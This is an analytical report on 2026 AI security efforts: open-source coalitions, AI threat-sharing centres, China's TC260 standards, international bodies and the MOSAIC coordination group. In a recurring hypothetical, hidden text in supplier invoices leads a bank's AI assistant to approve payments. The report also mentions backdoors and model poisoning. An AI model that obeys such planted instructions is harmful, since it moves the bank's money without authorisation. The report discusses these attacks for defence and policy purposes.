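Companies had an urgent reason to form coalitions in 2026, because AI had become good at finding flaws in open-source software and the volunteers who maintain that software couldn't keep up. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the bug reports they received changed. In January the developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports because too many were worthless AI output. After Anthropic released Mythos Preview through Glasswing in spring, and OpenAI followed with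 programmes of its own, many more of the reports were correct. The team behind the encryption library OpenSSL went from receiving about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70.

At least five efforts to deal with this followed between May and July:

| Effort | Launched by | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | May |
| Athena | Chainguard, a software security company | June |
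| Akrites | Linux Foundation | June |
| OSERA | FINOS, the Linux Foundation's forum for finance | June |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | NVIDIA | July |

Three of the five now belong to the Linux Foundation, which should help them divide the work. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* also says the alliance builds on Akrites and on the work of OpenSSF, the foundation's security project.

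Uncoordinated work can make this flood of reports harder to handle. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that the Linux kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. A coalition that merges duplicate reports before they reach maintainers would save them a lot of time, but several coalitions reporting separately could make the problem worse.

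The main criticism of the new groups is that they announce more than they deliver. Zenity therefore separates initiatives that have shipped something concrete from those that are at an early stage, too opaque to judge or dormant. SAFE shows why this distinction is useful. Kerravala reported on 4 August that the alliance had introduced SAFE "guidelines", but the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) described SAFE the same day as a draft meant to start a discussion. Readers of Kerravala's report might look for rules that did not exist yet.

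CoSAI has produced much more, though some of its news is about itself. Between February and May 2026, its *News & Blogs* had eight entries. Three were about a new sponsor or a donation, and two of those covered the same donation, a Cisco project for securing code that AI writes. The other five included CoSAI's research on agents.

| | Published or delivered | Promised | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
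| CoSAI | Papers on model signing, MCP and agent identity; principles for secure agents; a framework for dividing responsibility | A rubric for judging whether an organisation is ready to use AI securely; recommendations for executive risk committees | How many companies follow the papers |
| Frontier Model Forum | Technical reports; an agreement to share information | Continued sharing among members | What the members tell each other |
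| Project Glasswing | Restricted access to Mythos Preview | Better protection for the software it scans | How many flaws maintainers have repaired as a result |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | NOOA, an NVIDIA framework for testing and auditing agents; other open tools; the SAFE draft | A working SAFE exchange; shared standards with OpenSSF; guidance for policymakers | When SAFE will start |

The comparison is a little unfair to the alliance, which is only four months old, since CoSAI published its paper on model signing 14 months after its launch. Published documents are also a poor measure of Glasswing, whose results reach other people by email, and of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members may exchange their most valuable information in private. They are a fair measure of how productive CoSAI is, since it exists largely to give advice, but they don't show how much influence it has.

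### What an ISAC does

SAFE also resembles an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a much older kind of organisation that collects reports of threats from its members, analyses them and passes on warnings. ISACs go back to a 1998 US presidential directive, and most serve one industry, such as water, finance or healthcare.

Suppose a bank discovers hidden text in supplier invoices that makes its AI assistant approve payments. The bank tells FS-ISAC, the finance sector's information-sharing centre. Its analysts work out how the attack operates and warn other banks, ideally without naming the one that reported it. Those banks can then check their invoices before they lose money.

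A hospital that uses the same AI model may also be vulnerable, but it belongs to a different centre. FS-ISAC can pass the warning on through the National Council of ISACs, where the centres exchange information. The model's developer also needs to know, because it may be able to make the model harder to fool, but it may not belong to either centre.

In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan called on the Department of Homeland Security to set up an ISAC devoted to AI, with help from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber director. It would share threat information across all critical industries. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry.

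### One name, two organisations

The first problem was that a non-profit called AI-ISAC already existed. It had launched at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida in December 2023. The International Association of Certified ISAOs, which works with several kinds of information-sharing group, hosts it. AI-ISAC (2023) invited companies, government agencies, researchers and the police to join, and offered them threat intelligence, coordinated responses to attacks and access to a laboratory.

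The same organisation launched again in October 2025, three months after the White House plan. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced its "inauguration" under a new executive director, in almost the same words as the first release, and offered a free webinar. Neither release gives an example of a threat the centre has warned its members about. Much of an ISAC's work is private, so the centre may have done work it hasn't publicised, but outsiders have little evidence to judge it by.

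Zenity treats the non-profit as an operating organisation and thinks it and the federal centre should reconcile, or at least publish who does what. Otherwise a company with something to report has to guess which AI-ISAC to contact. Renaming the federal centre would solve most of that problem with less effort.

### The IT-ISAC's objection

The IT-ISAC, which has served technology companies since 2000, thinks the federal centre is unnecessary. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use. Nobody has created an ISAC for phishing or malware, and members benefit from a centre that looks at all threats together and tells them which matter most. The IT-ISAC already has forums for AI threats, other centres monitor them as well, and they share what they learn through the National Council. The government can send any intelligence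 it has about AI threats through these channels today.

The last point is hard to answer, because a new centre can't distribute information that agencies won't release, and agencies that are willing to release it don't have to wait for the centre.

The comparison with phishing is weaker. It holds for criminals who use AI to write better emails, because the victim needs the same defences as before. But the White House plan also covered attacks on AI systems themselves. In the invoice example, the weakness is in the model, and the model's developers are best placed to deal with it. An existing ISAC could bring them in, perhaps through a special group at the IT-ISAC, but a general discussion of AI-related threats among technology companies is not quite equivalent to that. The IT-ISAC also has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre could compete with it for members and attention.

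Having two ISACs for one industry wouldn't be new. The National Council of ISACs' *Member ISACs* lists 26 organisations, two of which serve the maritime industry. Neither AI-ISAC was on the list in late November 2026.

### A stalled federal centre

The government shared some of the IT-ISAC's concern. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the government didn't want to build something too similar to what companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A memo with several options was going through the agencies, and he knew of no launch date. He also wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't later feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

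Six months later, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed SAFE, which would do much of an AI-ISAC's work. The federal delay left room for SAFE, though the alliance may not have had the delay in mind.

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers. The Treasury, CISA and the defence department manage it, and its tasks include merging duplicate reports. According to Wiley Rein's briefing, Gold Eagle doesn't replace the existing ways of reporting an attack in progress.

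In October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure (Geller (2026), *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). CISA had no visible part in the task force then or a month later, when Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, quoted experts who thought it could struggle without the agency. CISA already works with infrastructure operators and has handled the public discussion of the AI-ISAC, so leaving it out makes it less clear who will finish the work on the AI-ISAC.

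On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Legal protection for such reports was uncertain because the 2015 Act had been due to expire on 30 September. In mid-November EconoTimes still described the Act as nearing its end, which suggests that Congress had extended it only briefly.

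There is no public sign that the federal AI-ISAC has opened. The bank with the doctored invoices would have these options:

| Channel | What it takes | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | Threats to financial companies | Operating |
| IT-ISAC | Threats to technology companies, including those involving AI | Operating |
| AI-ISAC in Florida | AI threats in any industry | Operating, according to Zenity |
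| Federal AI-ISAC | AI threats to critical infrastructure | No sign of a launch |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws found with AI, but not attacks in progress | Operating |
| SAFE | AI incidents and near misses | Draft for comment |

The bank should call FS-ISAC first, because it probably knows the people there and other banks face the same fraud. It should also tell the model's developer directly, since none of the centres can be sure of reaching the developer.

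A common format would make it easier to pass the same report through several channels. ETSI lists one called the AI Common Incident Expression, which consists of a global framework and a "common container" for the information. If the centres adopted it, the bank could describe the attack once, and FS-ISAC could forward the file to the others without rewriting it. Each centre would still have to decide how much of the file it may share.

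## China's standards committee and the international bodies

TC260, which wrote the Chinese guides on AI agents, is China's national standards committee for cybersecurity and data security. By April 2026 it had published more than 400 national standards and was working on over 80 others, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). In its August survey, Zenity claimed that "no meaningful channel" connects China's programme to other government-led efforts. Its evidence was that Chinese companies and research institutes draft the texts.

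### A committee with a regulator in the chair

TC260 answers to two parts of the government. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) issue its finished standards, and its chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's main internet and AI regulator (SESEC, *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026*, 2026). In Europe, the European Commission requests standards from CEN and CENELEC and checks the results, but it doesn't chair their committees.

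In spring 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI security, WG9, under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Applicants had to be legal persons registered in China and accept the committee's rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026). Foreign companies can meet the registration requirement through a local subsidiary. The group's 89 members include the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm.

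Members don't necessarily write the standards. TC260's best-known AI standard is GB/T 45654, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025). It lists 41 drafting organisations, all Chinese, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Zenity's description fits this standard but not WG9, which already had foreign members four months before the survey.

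### From voluntary standard to binding rule

The "T" in GB/T marks a voluntary standard, while a mandatory one is labelled "GB". A company may ignore a voluntary standard, but it still has to satisfy officials who may use that standard to judge its service. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public is bound by the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, and if the service could shape public opinion, the company has to file it with the authorities. GB/T 45654 is aimed mainly at such services, and its introduction says it supports filing, testing and evaluation. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* described an early draft in similar terms, as a supporting document with more specific and practical requirements than the Measures.

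TC260 moved quickly from rule to standard, publishing a technical document in February 2024 and a draft standard that May. SAMR issued the final text in April 2025. CSET, a US research centre that translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies are competing so hard and releasing models so fast.

| TC260 text | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
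| AI Security Standards System 1.0 | Plan for future standards | Draft; consultation in January and February 2025 |
| GB/T 45654, generative AI services | Voluntary standard | Issued April 2025; in force since 1 November 2025 |
| GB/T 45652, training data | Voluntary standard | Issued April 2025 |
| GB/T 45674, data annotation | Voluntary standard | Issued April 2025; in force since 1 November 2025 |
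| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Non-binding guidance | Published 15 September 2025 |
| Classification and grading of AI applications | National standard | At the comment-draft stage in April 2026 |
| Human-like AI services | Mandatory standard | In preparation; approval expected in April 2027 |

TC260 works closely with the regulator, CAC. CAC published draft rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, in December 2025 and final rules in April 2026. Alongside them, TC260 prepared a draft mandatory standard, which it now has to revise to match the final rules. CAC also proposed the mandatory standard on agents.

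The framework has a looser connection to the law. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare it to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework because both are guidance that could inform later standards, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. The record so far supports their prediction about speed. Four months after the first version of the framework, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, it called for organisations to draft a standard on grading AI risks, and a draft on grading was out for comment about six months later. ISO/IEC 27090 moved much more slowly, but it needed agreement from many countries.

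### What the generative AI standard counts as security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. GB/T 45654 translates its own title as "basic security requirements", but CSET chose "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. SESEC (2025) calls the framework the AI Security Governance Framework, while Sheehan and Singer call it the AI Safety Governance Framework, so an English reader could easily mistake it for two documents.

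An appendix to GB/T 45654 lists 31 risks in five categories:

| Category | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting people to subvert state power; harming the national image; pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright; disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation; invasion of privacy |
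| Unsuitability for sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in medicine or finance |

Most of the 31 risks concern what the model says, and none is an attack on a model. Under the standard, a provider must check a random sample of a website's data before collecting it, and can't use the site if more than 5 per cent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information". At least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The recommended method for assessing a service includes a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly.

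The standard also limits excessive caution. Providers must have at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss politics.

Attacks on models take up much less space in the same document. Providers must:

- monitor inputs for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks
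- check the model regularly for backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) and deal with any they find
- audit their development frameworks and code for vulnerabilities
- keep the environment where they train the model separate from the one where it runs

These duties would be familiar to a reader of ETSI's baseline standard, but the main text sets no numerical threshold for any of them.

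Security and content control overlap when an attacker tricks a chatbot into producing banned content. But content tests are a poor defence against other attacks. A website could plant a backdoor using harmless-looking sentences and easily pass the 5 per cent check. The rules on record-keeping would help more. Providers must keep records of data they collect themselves, and the suggested assessment checks for the time and source. ETSI only recommends recording the time and web address, so the Chinese text is a little stricter, although its rules on data sources seem to be mainly about permission to use the data.

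Under the definition used here, only the duties about attacks and some of the privacy protections are AI security. Discrimination and wrong medical advice are closer to AI safety, and political censorship is neither. The companion standard on training data covers the same mix of topics. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft, notes that the draft's idea of safety and security includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

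### Contacts in both directions

SESEC is a formal channel. The European Commission, the secretariat of the European Free Trade Association, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI pay for it, and it has had an expert in China since 2006. Its staff attended WG9's first meeting and published a list of the projects on its agenda. But SESEC's purpose is to exchange information and promote European standards, so its presence doesn't show that Europeans influence what TC260 writes.

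American companies can also comment on TC260's drafts. In August 2026, USITO, which represents them in China, passed on a 60-day call for comments on seven drafts (USITO's *TC260's Seven National Standards for Public Comments* (2026)). The drafts covered subjects such as industrial control systems.

Officers of other standards committees also speak at TC260's plenaries. Li Tieyan, Huawei's chief AI security expert, spoke at the spring plenary on trends in international cybersecurity standards. The agenda also lists him as vice-chair of ETSI's committee on securing AI. SESEC reports that Andreas Wolf, the chair of SC 27, gave a keynote at another plenary on the work and plans of that international committee, which is responsible for ISO/IEC 27090.

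China also takes part in ISO as a country through its national member, SAC, which has the same kind of vote as Britain's BSI or Germany's DIN. The government says China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 on general subjects and 49 on particular uses such as smart cities (Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026)). Security is only one of several subjects among the 29. The announcement doesn't name the committees behind the standards, so it's unclear how many come from SC 42 or SC 27. It's also unclear what "led" means. The announcement also mentions a guideline that China developed with several other countries on the risks of generative AI, including model poisoning, but SAMR still calls the guideline a proposal.

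Chinese standards also draw on foreign and international texts. China has long published its own edition of ISO/IEC 27001 as GB/T 22080. SESEC describes a new TC260 proposal on the personal information of AI users as aligned with NIST's framework, the EU's data protection law and ISO/IEC 27701, a privacy standard. GB/T 45654 relies more on Chinese sources. Its only normative reference is to a Chinese glossary, and it takes its definition of a classification model from another Chinese standard.

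Zenity's claim is wrong, because the European Commission pays for one of the channels. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that there is little public evidence of TC260 and NIST working together on AI security, or of contact with any foreign government changing a TC260 draft.

### Where China has a seat

China is not a member of the international network of government AI institutes. The network began in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India isn't a member either, although it set up its own institute in January 2025.

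The members first called themselves the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and their *Mission statement* included the aim of encouraging a general approach to AI safety "globally". In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

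The network's members have jointly tested models, including in several languages and as agents, according to Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*. In July 2026, 20 months after the network started, they finished their first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide, which builds on a NIST draft, advises independent evaluators on choosing and running existing tests that software can grade.

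China's absence from the membership matters less for AI security than it might seem, because the members' guide deals mostly with measuring what models can do. It leaves out "red-team" testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also leaves out tests of agents, though members plan to give agents particular attention in future guides, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If members then agree how to test agents against attack, Chinese testers would have a stronger reason to join.

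The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is open to nearly every state because it is part of the UN. By ETSI's count, its standards arm had 17 finished AI specifications and 30 in progress in December 2024. Many concerned multimedia and images, but the ITU has also run groups and workshops on AI security.

ISO, IEC and the ITU also work together on AI, and held an AI standards summit in Seoul in December 2025. The ITU hosts the AI Standards Exchange Database, which lists texts from several organisations. Like ETSI's directory, the database helps people find texts but doesn't help them decide which to use.

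| Body | Who belongs | Main products | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Joint tests; a guide to automated evaluation | Absent |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies | International standards, such as ISO/IEC 27090 | Member, through its national body |
| ITU | States, with companies and others taking part | Technical recommendations; the AI standards database | Member |
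| ETSI's AI security committee | ETSI's member organisations | EN 304 223 | A Huawei expert is vice-chair |
| TC260's WG9 | Organisations registered in China | National standards and guides | Host |

### Political choice or ordinary national work?

Politics clearly explains some of the separation. A regulator's deputy director chairs TC260, and the first risk category in its main AI standard is political. No committee in London or Brussels could adopt that list of risks, even with good contacts in Beijing. Politics affects the Western side too. In February 2026, NIST (2026) said its AI centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network of institutes. It's unclear whether China ever wanted to join the network or whether the members would have accepted it.

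Much of the rest looks like ordinary national standard-setting. TC260 wrote GB/T 45654 to support Chinese filing rules, just as CEN and CENELEC based prEN 18282 on one paragraph of the AI Act. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the governance framework is also mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published the framework with an official English translation, but released it during China's cybersecurity week, a few days before the UN General Assembly met. The requirement to register in China is less unusual than it sounds, since ISO also works through national bodies.

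The two explanations fit different parts of the standard. The content rules reflect a political decision, and Western texts contain little that a crosswalk could match them to. The duties on backdoors, injection and separate environments are ordinary technical advice that someone could easily match to ETSI's provisions.

Western bodies ignore one another even when no political barrier separates them, as the Cloud Security Alliance's and CoSAI's papers on agent identity show. They also overlook China's standards committee, TC260. ETSI's draft directory, for example, lists Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei as developer forums but has no entry for TC260. ETSI meant to put purely national bodies in an annex, but it listed the American agencies CISA and DARPA in the main text, so TC260's omission was probably an oversight.

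Central direction doesn't prevent duplication inside China either. TC260's spring agenda included two proposals from different organisations with the same title, on labelling network data. TC260 is also only one of several committees that write AI standards. In August, the industry ministry counted nearly 200 "key" standards for the sector (Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026)).

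The separation between China and the West costs companies more, though. A business that dislikes CoSAI's advice can follow the Cloud Security Alliance instead, but one that offers a chatbot in both China and the EU has to satisfy Chinese officials and comply with EU law, and evidence prepared for one may be irrelevant to the other.

TC260 now has a study group to compare Chinese and international cybersecurity standards and help China propose new ones. GB/T 45654 couldn't have cited the finished ISO/IEC 27090, which came out 18 months later, but WG9 can cite it in its next standards. If it does, companies will be able to reuse their security work in both markets more easily, even if the content rules still differ as much as they do now.

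## Attempts to coordinate, and the case against coordinating

Standards bodies often influence one another when one committee reads another's text and decides what to use. China's working group, for example, can cite ISO/IEC 27090 without asking permission. Two groups have tried the more ambitious task of getting many bodies to plan together. The Global Standards Collaboration has tried this in telecommunications since 1990. MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination) started in April 2026 and deals only with AI security.

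### The Global Standards Collaboration

Tony Rutkowski, who led the drafting of ETSI's directory, recounts the older group's history in *Global Standards Collaboration*, an early 2023 CircleID essay. An American telephone standards committee and several US government agencies invited the world's telecommunications standards bodies to a "summit" in Fredericksburg, Virginia, in spring 1990. National telephone monopolies were breaking up, and the organisers wanted standards bodies to stop holding back the change. Rutkowski chaired a session there and invited Vint Cerf, then chair of the Internet Architecture Board, who advised writing standards for running code.

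The group's clearest early success was free access to standards. At the second meeting, in 1991, ETSI's director general announced that ETSI would put its standards online free. That year the head of the ITU also let a small team of computer scientists turn the ITU's telephone standards into files that anyone could download. The team did the work in three weeks, without charge. Rutkowski says downloads exceeded paid sales by many orders of magnitude. ETSI and the ITU could each do this alone, without any other body giving something up.

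Dividing up the work was harder, because the members competed with one another. In 2011 they published 34 resolutions on general subjects. In 2012 they listed 19 "high interest subjects" and named a "prime" organisation for each. Two years later they adopted principles under which a new member needed the consensus of the existing ones, and they didn't look for new members. At the 2019 meeting in Montreux, 12 bodies gave presentations about their own work, and other talks covered four themes, two of them about AI. The members didn't meet again until April 2023.

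By then, people at ETSI had tried to list the standards venues relevant to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and found more than 750. The 12 bodies in Montreux were less than 2 per cent of that total.

Rutkowski is not a neutral witness. He helped to start the group, and he has drafted documents at ETSI, which he calls its most successful member. It is his opinion that most meetings ended in a "relatively meaningless" statement, and officials may settle things over dinner that never reach a communiqué. But the rule on new members is on record, and it is strange for a group that meant to include every kind of standards body.

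### What MOSAIC's founders agreed

MOSAIC began on 21 April 2026 at an invitation-only forum near Washington. The OWASP AI Exchange convened the forum and the SANS Institute co-hosted it. The SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) names seven founders: OWASP, SANS, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, CoSAI, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group. MOSAIC's *Collective coordination on AI security standardization* counts eight, because OWASP's two AI projects joined separately.

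MOSAIC's members stay fully independent and prefer loose coordination to more committees, so a member could agree to a definition in MOSAIC and still publish a different one in its next document. Any "mature initiative" working seriously on AI security may join, and outsiders can read the material and take part in discussions. The group works through GitHub under OWASP's governance principles.

The founders have described the group somewhat inconsistently. In the SANS announcement, Rob van der Veer, who led the forum, said the participants had agreed to coordinate "as a collective". Two weeks later, in *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, a message to OWASP's board, van der Veer (2026) wrote that MOSAIC "is not a collective" but a coordination platform. Van der Veer had also said that its job was "not to build another framework". But according to Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches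 to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026), the group will publish practical best practices. SANS illustrates the problem of fragmentation with a practitioner who opens ten documents and finds ten definitions of "AI risk", and if MOSAIC writes its own guidance, it may add another document to read.

Van der Veer told the board that, at worst, MOSAIC would be a map of a few initiatives in a standard format, with a list of issues to align on. At best, many organisations would use it to find experts and would end up speaking with "one voice".

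### What MOSAIC has delivered

| Promise | Public result |
|---|---|
| A shared platform | A website and a GitHub repository, both online by 9 June |
| A map of initiatives in a standard format | The repository links to a member list and a roadmap; no sign of a finished map |
| Common definitions of safety, security and risk | No public sign |
| A table linking terms and controls in existing texts | A trial version on OpenCRE, the open-source hub, which the AI Exchange introduced at the launch |
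| Practical best practices | No public sign |

In May, CIS said that working groups would "begin immediately", starting with terminology. Three weeks later, the group's repository, OWASP's *MOSAIC*, had no releases. This is weak evidence of slow progress, since people can add documents to GitHub without a formal release, and the group had had little time to agree on anything.

The founders' later silence is more worrying. In a summer review of its second year, CoSAI (2026) reports closer ties with OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance but doesn't mention MOSAIC. In November, the OWASP AI Exchange listed ten partners on its front page, including five of MOSAIC's eight founding initiatives, but didn't mention MOSAIC either. Both may have had other things to promote. Still, if MOSAIC had produced a common vocabulary by then, the project that started it would probably have said so.

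ETSI, ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and MITRE were not founders, and there is no public sign that any of them has joined. The ITU was represented at the meeting but isn't a founder either. The group therefore lacks the bodies that write Europe's formal AI security standards, and it lacks MITRE, which owns ATLAS, one of the main attack catalogues. Formal bodies would also find it hard to commit to the group's decisions. ISO's central office, for example, can't promise that dozens of national members will vote for a definition that seven organisations chose at a meeting in Virginia.

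MOSAIC is indirectly connected to some of these organisations. The AI Exchange's partners include ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and MITRE, but not ETSI, and van der Veer is OWASP's liaison to CEN-CENELEC. MOSAIC's *News & announcements* mentions a plan to align with SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI. This makes sense for vocabulary, which SC 42 writes, but the plan doesn't mention SC 27, the committee that wrote ISO/IEC 27090, the standard on attacks.

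A common vocabulary also depends on people who weren't at the forum. If MOSAIC now agreed on a definition of "AI security", NIST would have to use a different name for it in new documents because of the presidential order on "super intelligence".

Some of the same organisations also coordinate by giving each other committee seats. In *CosAI welcomes OWASP!*, van der Veer (2025) told OWASP's board that CoSAI had unanimously decided to invite OWASP onto its technical steering committee, as the first member that wasn't a paying sponsor. The Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, now have seats too. Committee members can object to a planned paper before anyone has written it. It's unclear whether the Cloud Security Alliance already had its seat in March 2026, when CoSAI published advice on agent identity that contradicts the alliance's own.

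In its August survey, Zenity found no shared working group connecting the Western groups that work on AI agents, and called for a light coordinating body to track who is doing what. CoSAI, OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and NIST had started a very similar effort, MOSAIC, four months earlier, but Zenity's recommendations don't mention it. Zenity may still be right about agents, since MOSAIC has no visible working group on them, but it is a bad sign that Zenity missed the field's main attempt at coordination while surveying the subject.

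### Does conflicting guidance cause harm?

The case for MOSAIC rests on four claims, each with less evidence than the one before: AI security guidance conflicts, the conflicts delay or mislead defenders, attackers benefit, and coordination would reduce the damage.

Some guidance conflicts. The Cloud Security Alliance rejects OAuth as a basis for agent identity, while CoSAI builds on it, and MITRE counts as prompt injection some attacks that NIST's glossary leaves out. But many texts only repeat each other, which wastes readers' time without misleading them. Having many frameworks isn't a problem in itself. SANS Institute's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026) recommends using NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the CIS Controls and MITRE's ATT&CK together. They complement each other because NIST's framework sets out goals, the CIS Controls are specific measures, and ATT&CK describes what attackers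 do.

It is plausible that conflicting guidance slows defenders down, but the evidence is mostly testimony. Rob T. Lee, SANS's chief AI officer, says defenders have complained of this for two years and that students get different answers from sources they respect. Lee is in a good position to hear such complaints, though SANS also sells training and co-founded MOSAIC. OWASP's repository describes teams that combine incompatible approaches or give up and "rely on hope", but gives no example. Faveri and colleagues say firms are unsure which texts to follow, but they cite earlier papers on AI governance, not interviews with security teams.

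The argument does not establish its claim of harm. SANS wrote in its announcement that the cost of fragmentation "shows up as real incidents", but the workforce survey figures it cited just before that concern skills gaps rather than fragmentation. In the survey, 60 per cent of organisations said their teams lack the skills to defend against current threats, and 27 per cent reported breaches linked to those gaps.

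The survey asked 947 respondents about cybersecurity in general, and 16 per cent of them worked in personnel or recruitment. According to SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), the 60 per cent are those who chose "not having the right staff" over "not enough staff" as the bigger problem. Those were the only two answers, so a company with a small skills problem and no shortage of people would be in that group. The 27 per cent ticked "experienced breach" in a list of effects of skills gaps.

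Neither question mentions conflicting standards. Asked for the main obstacle to closing skills gaps, 36 per cent of respondents said budget, 21 per cent time and 17 per cent a lack of qualified candidates. Only 2 per cent chose "other". Conflicting guidance may still have been an obstacle for some, because someone who lost a month to contradictory documents might have answered "time". But the survey provides no evidence that conflicting guidance causes breaches.

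Better evidence would be a case in which a company read CoSAI's and the Cloud Security Alliance's papers on agent identity, couldn't decide between them, and left its agents on shared passwords for three more months, during which an attacker stole one of them. Investigators would also have to establish that the dispute caused the delay and that either design would have stopped the attack. No such case seems to be public. Some may exist, since companies seldom publish how they chose their controls, but for now the link between such disputes and breaches is a guess.

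It is also unclear whether coordination would help. CoSAI, which companies founded in July 2024, gave much the same reason in its charter: guidelines were inconsistent, and the people writing them worked separately (CoSAI, 2024). The charter also let Google keep its own Secure AI Framework separate and decide what to contribute. CoSAI has since published useful papers, but it has also become one of the bodies that MOSAIC exists to coordinate.

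In at least one encouraging case, CoSAI endorsed OpenSSF's format for signing models. But it did so seven months before MOSAIC existed, and the two groups already shared some people.

### How experts rank standards and shared terms

Gekker and colleagues give some idea of how much the field should spend on this. They interviewed senior experts, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects by importance. Seven others judged how difficult each project would be. The paper combines importance, effort and how much others are already doing into a cost-effectiveness score, and publishes one top ten for importance and another for cost-effectiveness.

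| Project | Rank by importance | Rank by cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A hub of trusted tools, guidance and teaching material | Not in the top ten | 1 |
| Sharing information about threats and incidents | 2 | 6 |
| Technical standards for AI security | Not in the top ten | 7 |
| A standard taxonomy of terms | Not in the top ten | 9 |

These experts seem to value shared terms mainly because they take little effort. The same seems true of the hub, which someone can build without the agreement of any standards body. MOSAIC's planned map of initiatives would serve part of the hub's purpose, so even van der Veer's worst case would be of some use. Incident sharing ranks above standards on both lists, which suggests that a working channel for reports may be worth more than a common glossary.

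The project on standards also aims to write new ones rather than reduce their number. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems, and the paper acknowledges that more AI security standards could expand its market. RAND had independent reviewers look for this kind of bias. Only 14 people scored the projects, so inviting a few different people could have moved a project several places, and I wouldn't give much weight to the difference between seventh and ninth.

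### Rutkowski's case against avoiding duplication

Rutkowski thinks standards bodies shouldn't try to avoid duplication. In the CircleID essay, he calls avoiding it "a nice theoretical construct" that is wrong-headed and dangerous for competition.

Rutkowski's main worry is that a group of standards bodies can act as a cartel. Suppose ETSI and CoSAI agreed that only ETSI would write about agents and only CoSAI about signed models. If ETSI's text turned out badly, nobody else would be working on a better one. A few companies with enough influence in ETSI's committee could also write the requirements around their own products, and users would have no alternative. Rutkowski says that some of the people who complained of duplication were promoting their products in bodies they controlled. He also objects to the label "accredited" because it makes everyone else's standards look inferior.

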